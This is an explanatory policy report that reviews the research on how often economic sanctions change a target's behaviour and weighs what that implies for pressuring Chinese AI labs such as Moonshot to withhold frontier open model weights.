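# How often economic sanctions work, and what that implies for stopping the release of frontier AI weights

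## What are economic sanctions, and what would they have to prevent?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that a government imposes, or threatens to impose, to change the conduct of a foreign state, firm or person. Scholars call the government or coalition applying the pressure the "sender" and the party under pressure the "target". According to Iacoviello (2025) in *International Economic Sanctions*, governments use ordinary tariffs to protect domestic industry or raise revenue, but use sanctions to get political concessions from foreign parties.

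The use of economic sanctions has grown quickly. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier. The United States accounts for almost half in most years. Researchers disagree about how often the target gives way, with published rates ranging from about 5 percent to more than a third. In 2026 the United States threatened to sanction Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its most capable AI models for anyone to download. In this unfamiliar setting, sanctions would have to stop a company from putting a file on the internet.

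### Instruments and purposes

Senders choose among several instruments and often combine them:

- A trade ban stops exports to the target, imports from it, or both. The target loses customers or supplies and pays more to replace them.
- An asset freeze locks up money and property that the target holds within the sender's jurisdiction, so the target can neither spend nor sell them.
- The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled US goods, software or technology without a licence. A listed firm loses inputs, such as advanced chips, that it may not find elsewhere.
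- Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties that keep doing business with a sanctioned target. A foreign bank that has to choose between the target and the American market will usually drop the target.

Complete trade bans have become very rare. Felbermayr and colleagues find that they have covered fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries since 2003, and suggest that sanctioning countries want to avoid the collateral damage. About 80 percent of the sanctions regimes in force in 2023 targeted finance, travel, arms or military ties and did not restrict trade directly. Financial sanctions can still have a wide reach, as they did against Iran in 2011 and 2012. The United States and the European Union targeted the payment channels to Iran's central bank rather than the ships carrying its oil, which Iacoviello says dissuaded much of the world from dealing with Iran.

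A sender can use any of these instruments to coerce, to constrain or to signal. To coerce a target, it tries to do enough economic harm that the target is better off changing its policy, and it offers relief in return for the change. The offer matters as much as the harm, because a target that expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does has no reason to comply and good reason to find ways around them. A sender may instead want to constrain the target by taking away its ability to do something, whether or not it changes its mind. American controls on chip-making technology are an example, since Iacoviello sees little expectation that Washington will lift them in response to anything China does. Some sanctions mainly signal disapproval to voters at home or to other governments that might act the same way.

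Chip controls are a constraining sanction. They may leave Chinese laboratories with weaker AI models to publish, but they do not affect the laboratories' decision to publish whatever they manage to build. A coercive sanction would have to change that decision.

Coercion takes two forms. Compellence is pressure on a target to change something it is already doing, and deterrence is a threat meant to keep a target from doing something it has not yet done. The League of Nations tried both. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, British and French delegates agreed that the League should be able to cut an aggressor off from the world economy, hoping this threat would deter future wars. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 anyway, League members tried to compel it to stop by restricting its credit and banning sales of military parts to it. They did not restrict oil sales, and the invasion continued.

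### Open weights and their publishers

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training. There are often more than a trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. A company that releases open weights publishes them, so users can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for their own tasks, subject to the licence, as Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Frontier weights are the weights of a model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

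Open weights alone do not meet the standard definition of open source AI, which also requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with that information.

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Moonshot's three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro led the field in early December 2026 (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). When Moonshot unveiled it in October, it scored above Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Z.ai, another Beijing company, is close to this group. Its GLM-5.3 tied with the earlier Kimi K3 on a software-engineering test, according to a Chinese news summary of the autumn report from Hugging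 Face, the main site for sharing open models (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen models have the largest following among developers, who have built more than 170,000 derivatives of them. Yet Alibaba sells its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, only through an API (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Companies can have their own reasons for withholding weights, so a closed release after a sanctions threat is weak evidence that the threat worked.

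Fewer laboratories outside China release strong open models. Amazon published the strongest American one, Ergo, on 1 December. Meta became known for open models with its Llama series but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through an API. Mozilla noted in September that a major US laboratory had since returned to open weights. France's Mistral is the only laboratory outside the United States and China that observers regularly place near the frontier, but the National Law Review rates its flagship as a strong open model rather than a frontier one.

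The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks and data running to May. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer gaps. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model, released in June, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of six months.

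Raschka finds shorter lags for the newest releases. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched a model's score to when that model's weights became public. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Five days after Kimi's weights came out, Anthropic advanced the frontier again with Claude Fable 5.2.

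Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. CAISI uses some private tests that it wrote itself, so developers cannot have tuned their models to them. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same two models scored 91.4 and 95.5. Public benchmarks therefore probably somewhat understate how far open models lag, and Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. However, CAISI's overall estimates are for models older than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag of two to eight months is consistent with all of this evidence.

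Open models show a similar lag in the skills that worry governments most, such as hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at such tasks. A government that tracks the best closed models therefore has some months' warning of what open models will be able to do.

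### Why nobody can take a release back

A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them, whereas a government can withdraw an army or repeal a law. CAISI's testers downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on servers they controlled, as any well-equipped user could. Access to a closed model can be cut off. The National Law Review reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and most of the world could not use them for almost three weeks. No such order works on a file that is already on thousands of private machines. People who run a model themselves can also remove its built-in refusals. Britain's institute accordingly warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The export controls on AI models that China's commerce ministry proposed in October leave out weights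 that are already public, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Sanctions imposed after a release can only punish the publisher and discourage the next release.

### Three possible demands

The narrowest demand a sender could make is that a firm withhold one named model. Compliance is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the weights have been published, but the sender has little time to act. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). For K3.1 Pro, the interval was twelve days. A sender that waits for the announcement has less than two weeks to make a threat, convince the firm that it is serious and get an answer.

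A sender could instead demand that a firm stop publishing any model above a set threshold. This is partly deterrence, because it concerns models that do not exist yet, and partly compellence, because the firm has to abandon a practice that has won it users and trust abroad. It also requires a workable threshold, which is hard to write, as China's October draft shows. The draft would require an export licence for the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold by outside estimates, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. American regulators have used the same number, so a demand based on it would have covered none of the models then in dispute. Four Chinese models did exceed two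 trillion parameters, but a laboratory can avoid that threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The top ten differs from one leaderboard to the next.

The third demand is that the government restrain its firms. A government can bind every lab on its territory, including those with no foreign business for a sender to threaten. Beijing evidently sees some reason to control the most capable models. Its commerce ministry has cited the risk that non-state actors might use them against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the same draft promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, leaves open whether the result will be real control or extra paperwork. A sender making this demand also confronts a major economy instead of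 a single company, and if the sender were the United States, it would be asking Beijing to forbid something that Amazon did on 1 December.

People disagree about whether to prevent such releases. Supporters of prevention argue that publishing the weights gives everyone dangerous abilities at once, including people whom no provider would knowingly serve. They can point to CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks to build software exploits and answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

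Those who would allow release answer that open weights let users inspect and modify a model, keep their data on their own machines and often pay less. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth in the use of open weights to these advantages. The US government's order to Anthropic in June also gave foreign customers a clear reason to prefer a model that no government can switch off.

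## How often have sanctions changed a target's policy?

Most estimates go back to a single collection of cases. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott started it in 1982 to test the common view that sanctions never work. With Kimberly Ann Elliott, they published 103 case studies in 1985 and a larger second edition in 1990. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup there in 2000. It concludes that sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34 percent of cases.

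In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the forty successes in the second edition and accepted five, which brings the success rate below 5 percent. The two figures differ widely, although they cover largely the same history.

### The original count

Hufbauer and colleagues count a case as economic sanctions when a government withdraws, or threatens to withdraw, customary trade or financial relations to change another state's political behaviour. They include suspensions of foreign aid but exclude ordinary bargaining over trade or taxes and most controls on exports of weapons and military supplies. They do include the Western embargoes of the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War, because the United States and some of its allies also wanted to weaken those economies.

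An episode starts with the first official threat or the first measure on record. It ends when one side changes its policy significantly or the campaign gradually lapses. A dispute with several targets, goals or phases has a separate entry for each, so the American campaign against Cuba has three. The 174 cases produce 204 entries, and the published percentages are shares of those entries.

The list has acknowledged gaps. It probably omits many disputes between smaller powers, which often have little documentation in English. It may also omit threats that a government made in private and never carried out, and if any of those threats worked, it undercounts successes.

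Each entry has two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that result.

| Score | Policy result | Contribution of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Negative |
| 2 | Unclear, possibly positive | Little or none |
| 3 | Goals partly achieved | Substantial |
| 4 | Goals largely or entirely achieved | Decisive |

They then multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. The successes are the entries with at least a 3 on both scales, since a 4 and a 2 give only 8.

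For example, the countries that imposed sanctions on South Africa wanted apartheid to end, and it did, so the case scores 4 for policy result. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that American and UN sanctions made a substantial but not decisive contribution, which scores 3. Multiplying the two scores gives 12, which counts as a success. South Africa was not among the forty successes counted in 1990, when apartheid was still in force, so the result can depend on when researchers score a case.

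Haiti, by contrast, counts as a failure even though the senders got what they wanted. Its military ruler, Raoul Cédras, lost power, which also earns a 4. However, the sanctions drove desperate migrants to leave for the United States, and the sanctions' contribution is scored at 1, so the product is only 4. Senders also got at least part of what they wanted in every case that scored 8 and in about a third of those that scored 6. The 34 percent is therefore lower than the share of cases in which the sender's goal was at least partly met.

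In other respects the standard is lenient. A score of 9 requires only that the sender achieved part of its goal. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* describes the sanctions' contribution behind that score as "substantial" in one chapter and "modest" in another, and its second edition used "modest contribution" for a contribution score of 3. A government can partly comply with a demand by freeing some of its political prisoners or agreeing to a flawed election, but a laboratory that has published a model's weights has not partly complied with a demand to withhold them.

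The authors say that the scores rest on judgement. They drew on the conclusions of scholars who had studied each episode, an approach that works best when there are at least two such scholars. In *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, a review for the US National Research Council, Jentleson (2000) finds the evidence behind the scores "exceedingly limited" and mostly second-hand. Small differences between categories, some of which contain fewer than twenty entries, may therefore be unreliable.

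The second and third editions give the same overall rate but different rates for particular goals. The 1990 figures below are as Pape reproduces them.

| Goal of the sanctions | 1990 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Destabilising or changing a regime | 11 of 21 (52%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
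| Impairing military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| All goals | 41 of 120 (34%) | 70 of 204 (34%) |

The 1990 total also counts five cases twice because each appears under two goals. One of them, the American pressure on Egypt in 1963, counts as a success under both. Without the duplicates, there are 40 successes in 115 cases, or just under 35 percent.

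Sanctions seemed to work best at bringing down governments in the 1990 second edition, but at winning small concessions in the 2007 third edition. New cases explain some of this change, but the categories also changed. The second edition gave human rights and nuclear non-proliferation as examples of modest goals. The third put efforts to stop a country from acquiring nuclear weapons under military impairment and grouped democratisation with regime change. The number of modest entries fell from 51 to 43 while the collection grew by 84. Some of the improvement for modest goals probably comes from moving difficult cases to other categories.

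Hufbauer and colleagues may classify a goal as major if the target takes it more seriously than the sender does. A demand that Moonshot hold back the weights of one model looks modest from Washington, but if Beijing treated it as an attack on its technology policy, the relevant historical success rate would be about 30 percent instead of about 50.

### The recount

Pape asks whether sanctions can win political concessions without military force. He counts a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and no other explanation for what the target did is more credible.

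The third test depends largely on timing. If the target gave way long after the sanctions began but shortly after a military threat, he credits the threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time. If the economic and military pressure came within days of each other and the leaders made no such statement, he calls the case indeterminate.

He also distinguishes economic sanctions from trade wars, in which a state seeks better commercial terms, and from economic warfare, in which it tries to weaken an enemy's armed forces. He would call an American threat against China over human rights a sanction, and the same threat over copyright a trade war. By that definition, a threat meant to stop dangerous weights from spreading would be a sanction, while one meant to protect American labs' sales would be part of a trade war.

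Robert Pape removes thirty-five cases from the list of sanctions successes, eighteen of them because force settled the dispute. In six of these eighteen, the target conceded only after losing a war. For example, Indian troops took the state of Hyderabad in four days in September 1948. Biafra, which had broken away from Nigeria, held out under blockade for two and a half years until 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds.

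In seven more cases, Pape attributes the outcome to the threat of superior force, which did not always come from the sender. Rhodesia's white minority government was under sanctions for ten years from 1965 with little damage to its economy. It sought a settlement only after guerrillas had begun to operate from Mozambique with more Soviet and Chinese military aid. In the remaining five, a foreign-sponsored coup or assassination removed the target's leader. American officials told the South Vietnamese generals plotting against President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 that Washington would recognise and support a new regime, so Pape does not credit sanctions with Diem's fall.

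In another eight cases he finds no meaningful concession. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt toned down his anti-American speeches only briefly. India had already decided in 1965 to adopt the farm policies Washington was demanding. Brazil cancelled its military aid agreement with the United States in 1977, before Washington could use the aid to press it on human rights.

He reclassifies six cases as trade disputes. Four concerned compensation for expropriated property, one the price of Chilean copper, and one the volume of Soviet-Finnish trade. In the last three cases he removes, he cannot tell whether sanctions worked. The Netherlands gave up its war in Indonesia in 1949 when it was losing on the ground and also stood to lose American Marshall Plan aid, and either reason would have been enough. Lesotho faced a South African economic blockade and commando raids at the same time. Canada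 got the European Community and Japan to promise not to pass on its uranium, but there is no evidence that either had ever passed it on.

Five successes are left:

- The Soviet Union released six British nationals accused of spying, under British pressure in 1933.
- South Korea dropped its plan to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant from France in the mid-1970s, after pressure from the United States and Canada.
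- Canada agreed in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, after the Arab League objected.
- El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to release three prisoners convicted of murdering American citizens.
- Nepal agreed in 1990 to consult India on defence, thirteen months after India had partly closed the border over a purchase of Chinese anti-aircraft guns.

Pape has doubts even about some of these. He finds no evidence that the Soviet or Salvadoran government wanted to act otherwise, and he says South Korea's reasons are unclear. In Nepal, a domestic uprising brought in the government that made the concession. Still, South Korea, Canada and El Salvador each refrained from something they had not yet done, which is the kind of result a sender would want when trying to prevent the release of a model.

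Removing the force cases reduces the forty successes to 22, or 19 percent of the 115 cases. Also removing the cases of no concession leaves 14, or 12 percent. Removing the trade disputes then leaves 8, and removing the indeterminate cases leaves 5, or 4 percent. The objection about force accounts for about half of the total drop.

Pape also gives a second rate, which excludes thirty entries that he argues should never have been in the collection because they were trade disputes, strategic embargoes, wartime measures or duplicates. Five of the remaining 85 cases were successes, a rate of 6 percent, or 9 percent if the three indeterminate cases are counted as successes. He seems to have subtracted the five duplicates from a total that already excluded them. If so, the remainder should be 90, which gives the same rounded percentages.

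### Facts, definitions and credit

Elliott defended the original count in 1998, and Pape answered her. She and her co-authors conceded little in the book's third edition, published in 2007, which still illustrates success with several cases that Pape had rejected.

Uganda is one of the eighteen force cases. Both sides agree that Idi Amin lost power in the late 1970s, as Britain and the United States had wanted. Hufbauer and colleagues give the outcome a 4, while Pape removes the case because a Tanzanian invasion defeated Amin. If sanctions weakened Amin before the invasion, they could count as a substantial contribution under Hufbauer and colleagues' rule, but the invasion would still be the better explanation for his fall, which is what matters under Pape's. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a success need not mean that sanctions determined the outcome. Much of the dispute over the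 eighteen cases therefore comes from how each side assigns credit.

Hufbauer and colleagues disagree with Pape about cause in the case of Suriname. They use the Dutch suspension of aid between 1982 and 1988 as their example of a substantial contribution. Pape holds that sanctions contributed nothing and that the country's ruler, Desi Bouterse, was responding to a guerrilla threat. Because the dispute is about Bouterse's reasons rather than definitions, better evidence about those reasons could settle it.

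Other disputes are factual. Pape says that the League of Nations considered economic sanctions against Greece in 1925, rejected them and sent ships instead. If so, the case should not be in the collection, but the third edition still lists it among the League's successes.

The Iranian hostage crisis is harder to classify. Hufbauer and colleagues say that the American freeze on Iranian assets in 1979 played an important role in resolving it. Pape counts the case as "no concessions", because the United States had to lift its sanctions, freeze the shah's assets and bar American firms from making claims against Iran. But Iran released the hostages, as the United States had demanded, and lifting sanctions in return for compliance is a normal part of coercion. Pape's evidence therefore shows that Iran did make a concession, though the United States had to give up a lot to get it.

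Whether the expropriation cases belong in the count depends on how sanctions are defined. Hufbauer and colleagues include them because such disputes often had a political and ideological side during the Cold War. That reason fits Peru in 1968 better than Mexico in 1938. Pape replies that domestic politics enters nearly every commercial negotiation. Including the cases would make little difference to the success rate. Even if all six trade disputes were restored, Pape would count only four as successes, because he thinks that France failed to coerce Tunisia and the United States failed to coerce Chile. That would make nine successes in 115 cases, or 8 percent.

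A wider definition of success could raise the rate. In *Economic Statecraft* (1985), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that sanctions partly succeed if they harm a target for not complying. Pape objects that sanctions could never fail by this definition. Jentleson takes a middle position. He wants researchers to record degrees of success and weigh the gains against the drawbacks, but warns against a standard so low that any achievement counts as success.

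A weakness of Pape's recount is that it could only lower the number of successes, because he re-examined the recorded successes but did not check whether any recorded failures were really successes. Jentleson thinks such false negatives are a bigger problem than false positives. Some sanctions may have worked while another part of the sender's strategy failed, and others may have failed only because the sender designed or applied them badly. The first group would raise the success rate if researchers could identify it. Forecasts should still count the second group as failures, since future senders will make mistakes too.

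Supporters of sanctions also argue that some of the eighteen force cases might have become genuine successes if the sender had waited. Pape finds that the force cases lasted 30 months on average, while the target gave way after an average of 14 months in the eight cases he counts as successful or indeterminate. Most of the force cases had therefore already had more time than a typical success needed. This makes the argument less plausible, but eight cases is a small sample, and a slow success might look like a failure to a government deciding whether to go to war.

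The force objection matters most for a dispute about model weights, because a sender trying to stop a release would almost certainly have to rely on economic pressure alone. A success that needed an army or a coup is therefore a poor precedent. Even if all the other objections are rejected, the starting estimate should be about 19 percent rather than 34.

### Larger databases

Researchers have since built larger collections with different aims. Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) covers threats as well as sanctions that took effect, so it can include targets that gave way before sanctions were imposed. EUSANCT is a later collection by Patrick Weber and Gerald Schneider. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium judges separately whether sanctions coerced a target, constrained it or sent a signal. A single success rate would not show that an arms embargo had constrained a militia, by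 leaving it short of ammunition, without changing its aims.

The Global Sanctions Data Base includes cases from all three collections and from the original one, according to Felbermayr and colleagues. Its fourth release has 1,547 cases for 1950–2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). It records sanctions that governments imposed but not those they only threatened, so it cannot show how often a target backs down before sanctions begin.

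The newer database also divides disputes into much smaller cases. Yalcin and colleagues identify a case by a distinct official document, such as a US executive order, or by media reports. They count 25 new sanctions regimes against Russia in 2022 alone, while the older collection has only three entries for four decades of American pressure on Cuba. One long, unsuccessful dispute can therefore carry far more weight in the newer database.

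The number of cases also depends on how hard the researchers look. The first release had 729 cases up to 2016, and the second added 306 pre-2016 cases that the compilers had missed. If the missed cases were less prominent, a rate calculated from the first release would mostly have described the better-known ones.

The compilers record the outcome for each stated objective as total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement, failure or sanctions still in force. Felbermayr and colleagues say they take these outcomes from public documents and announcements by the sending governments. They advise caution when a sender ends sanctions after many years, since its aims may have changed by then. A government that wants to drop an unsuccessful policy also has a reason to call it a success. The outcome categories don't separately measure how much the sanctions contributed, so a case could be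 recorded as a success even if a military defeat produced the result the sender wanted.

For sanctions in defence of human rights, the success rate depends heavily on how unfinished cases are counted. Of the 455 cases, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure, and about 40 percent are still in force. The success rate is therefore about 40 percent of all cases but 67 percent of those that have ended, or 75 percent if settlements also count as successes. The two higher rates leave out every case that has continued without a result. This problem is worst for recent years, since 95 percent of the sanctions that began in the 2020s remain in place.

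Using the database, Felbermayr and colleagues find that, among sanctions with aims other than security, those meant to change a specific policy failed most often. In the older collection's 2007 count, however, modest policy changes had the highest success rate of any goal. The two categories only partly overlap, because a specific policy may be trivial to the target or central to its security. Demanding a halt to open releases would count as seeking a specific policy change, but that classification doesn't indicate how much the target would mind.

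Senders often state several objectives, so the nine objectives appear 2,147 times across the 1,547 cases. To calculate an overall success rate, a researcher must therefore decide whether a case counts as a success when the sender achieved any of its aims, its main aim, or all of them. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) reports that a 2023 survey by Clifton Morgan and co-authors, which used an earlier release of the data, found that about a third of sanctions succeeded on average. That is close to the 34 percent from the older collection, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the two come from different rules and partly from the same cases.

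Djankov and Su try to avoid relying on a sender's claims. Using data for 1993–2022, they match each type of sanctions with a measure of conditions in the target country, such as conflict deaths or respect for civil liberties. They conclude that sanctions against war and terrorism have a deterrent effect, while those over human rights and democracy tend to fail. Their worldwide results do not clearly support this contrast, because sanctions are associated with both more conflict deaths and less respect for civil liberties. Senders may choose countries where conditions are already bad, which would make even useful sanctions look harmful.

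### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main counts differ in almost every respect that affects a percentage.

| Source | Unit counted | Period | Rule for success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition, as Pape reports it | A dispute, with extra entries for some second goals | 1914–1990 | Goal at least partly achieved, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% (41 of 120) |
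| Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007 edition | A dispute, with separate entries for some targets, goals and phases | 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly achieved, with at least a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% (70 of 204) |
| Pape, all cases | The disputes in the 1990 edition | 1914–1990 | Significant political concession after sanctions or a threat of them, with no more credible explanation | 4% (5 of 115) |
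| Pape, valid cases only | The same, without trade disputes, strategic embargoes and wartime measures | 1914–1990 | The same | 6% (5 of 85) |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, human rights cases, from Felbermayr and colleagues | A sanctions decision in an official document or media report | 1950–2023 | Total or partial success according to public documents and the sender's announcements | About 40% of 455, with about 40% still in force |

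The average of 34 percent and 4 percent is 19 percent. Removing the force cases from the 1990 successes also leaves a rate of 19 percent, but this is a coincidence, because the average would be the same even if force had played no part in any of them. The average combines two assessments of the same disputes and doesn't follow any rule that either side proposed.

Adding the newer database would make matters worse because it includes many of the older cases, so a famous episode such as Rhodesia would count several times. Weighting each study by its number of cases would give most of the influence to the database that divides disputes into the smallest pieces, though more executive orders do not strengthen the evidence about any one dispute. The studies also treat unfinished sanctions differently. The 1990 count could list a continuing campaign as a failure and later change it to a success,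 while the newer database leaves the outcome open.

A sound comparison would apply each rule to the same full list of disputes, including the failures. Researchers could then see how far the success rate falls when they exclude successes that involved force, and how far it rises when they accept partial concessions. The 1997 recount comes closest, but it applied the stricter rule only to the recorded successes.

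All the studies in the table are also an imperfect match for sanctions against an AI laboratory, because they classify sanctions by a government's aims towards another country, even where the measures fall on firms or individuals. South Korea's cancelled reprocessing plant is a useful precedent for pressing a state to give up a technology, but it does not show whether a private company would abandon a product that its own government allows it to publish.

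## What raises or lowers the odds of success?

An overall success rate is a poor guide to any one dispute, because senders demand different things from very different targets. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that separate successes from failures, and turned them into nine "commandments" for governments. Malcolm Baldrige, Ronald Reagan's commerce secretary, reportedly put them on an index card for cabinet debates. Drury (1992), in *Reconsidering Economic Sanctions*, lists the version in the 1990 edition:

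- Make modest demands.
- Do not expect much from international cooperation.
- Choose weak targets, especially ones already in distress.
- Sanction friends rather than adversaries.
- Act quickly, because long campaigns tend to fail.
- Impose heavy costs on the target.
- Avoid sanctions that cost the sender a lot.
- Add military or covert measures where they would help.
- Think through the consequences before starting.

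### Retesting the advice

Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, tested this advice on the data behind it. He used an ordered logit, a statistical model that estimates how each condition shifts the chance of a better outcome while holding the others constant. Most of the recommended relationships were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. With little more than a hundred cases, the test could also miss a real effect, so his result weakens the advice without disproving it.

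Two of the original claims held only in certain circumstances. International cooperation made sanctions less likely to succeed only when no international organisation was involved. Other countries' attempts to undermine sanctions worked only when the target had depended on the sender for its imports.

A factor can also look important in one statistical model and irrelevant in another that controls for different things. To address this, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, ran a model for every combination of 18 factors from earlier research. That gives 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 models, with each factor appearing in 131,072 of them. They call a factor robust if its effect keeps the same direction and is statistically significant almost regardless of the other factors in the model. They call it weakly robust if the direction is consistent but about half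 the estimates are insignificant.

Their 842 cases come from TIES and cover 1971 to 2000. They counted full compliance, partial compliance and negotiated settlements as successes. They analysed threats and imposed sanctions together and then separately. Only two factors were robust in all three analyses: severe or major costs to the target, and the involvement of an international institution. In the combined analysis, seven more factors were weakly robust and the other nine had no systematic effect.

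The number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is, since they all use the same cases. The significance threshold was also lenient, so a factor with no effect would pass it about one time in ten. The exercise is most useful for identifying published findings that depend on a researcher's choice of control variables.

Publication bias is a further problem. Researchers and journals may favour results that are significant or that fit what they already believe, often unconsciously, as the International Institute of Social Studies notes. The published studies would then exaggerate the real effects. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, looked for this bias in 334 estimates from 37 studies. They examined three factors: how much the sender and target had traded, how long the sanctions lasted, and how good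 relations had been beforehand. Their test starts from this equation:

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × standard error + random error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. Without publication bias, imprecise studies should overestimate and underestimate the effect about equally, so β₁ should be close to zero. If imprecise studies mostly report large effects in the expected direction, similar studies with small effects have probably gone unpublished, and β₁ moves away from zero. β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

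The researchers found significant bias for all three factors. They class its size (β₁), which ranged from 0.34 to 1.37, as modest to substantial. After correction for this bias, the effects were 0.111 for trade, −0.012 for duration and 0.695 for prior relations. All three were statistically significant and had the expected sign.

Four years earlier, much the same team had found no significant effect for any of the three factors. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 studies, corrected for publication bias, and found that the bias had grown over time. The 2025 paper expanded the dataset and calculated its final estimates for a hypothetical study with chosen features, such as the Hufbauer data, a logit model and publication in a high-ranking journal. The two analyses cover nearly the same literature, so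 their results probably differ mostly because of method. The three effects may be real, but the evidence is too uncertain to give them much weight in a forecast.

### Costs to the target and the sender

In the simplest account of coercion, a target gives in when defying a demand would hurt it more than complying. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, a study of how the United States enforces its sanctions, calls the link between the target's costs and success "one of the strongest empirical findings in the sanctions literature". Bapat and colleagues found this link in every model that included the target's costs, but they list two earlier studies that found no significant effect, by Bonetti in 1998 and by Jing and co-authors in 2003.

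The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. TIES relies on coders' judgement of whether the target's costs were severe or major, and Bapat and colleagues do not convert the result into percentage points. Coders who know that a target gave way may also rate its costs higher, which would inflate the correlation.

A sender can impose heavy costs only if the target has something to lose. One measure of this is trade with the sender, which both the 2025 meta-analysis and the sensitivity analysis of imposed sanctions link to success. For threats, however, Bapat and colleagues found no clear relationship with trade dependence, which they call a puzzle. One possible explanation is that targets doubt the sender will give up that trade.

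The sender's own costs could raise or lower the odds of success. Expensive sanctions are hard to keep up, which is why Hufbauer and colleagues advised against them. But a government that accepts losses at home may convince the target that it is serious. In the sensitivity analysis, the estimates fell about evenly on both sides of zero, and the earlier studies it lists include one positive result, one negative and two that were insignificant. The sender's costs are therefore of little use for predicting whether sanctions will succeed, though they may still determine whether the sender acts at all.

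### The size of the demand

A target should concede more readily when it has less to give up. In the 2007 count by Hufbauer and colleagues, modest demands succeeded 21 percentage points more often than other demands. Changes to the categories probably account for part of that gap, however, and data from the Global Sanctions Data Base suggest the opposite pattern.

Bapat and colleagues used a related measure called issue salience. A dispute is highly salient if the sender wants to contain another state's political influence or military behaviour, destabilise its regime, settle a territorial dispute, improve human rights or stop weapons proliferation. A demand to keep dangerous model weights off the internet would probably count as stopping weapons proliferation. In their combined analysis, senders did better on less salient issues, but the effect was only weakly robust. For threats alone,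 they report that senders did better on more salient issues, and that the effect was robust.

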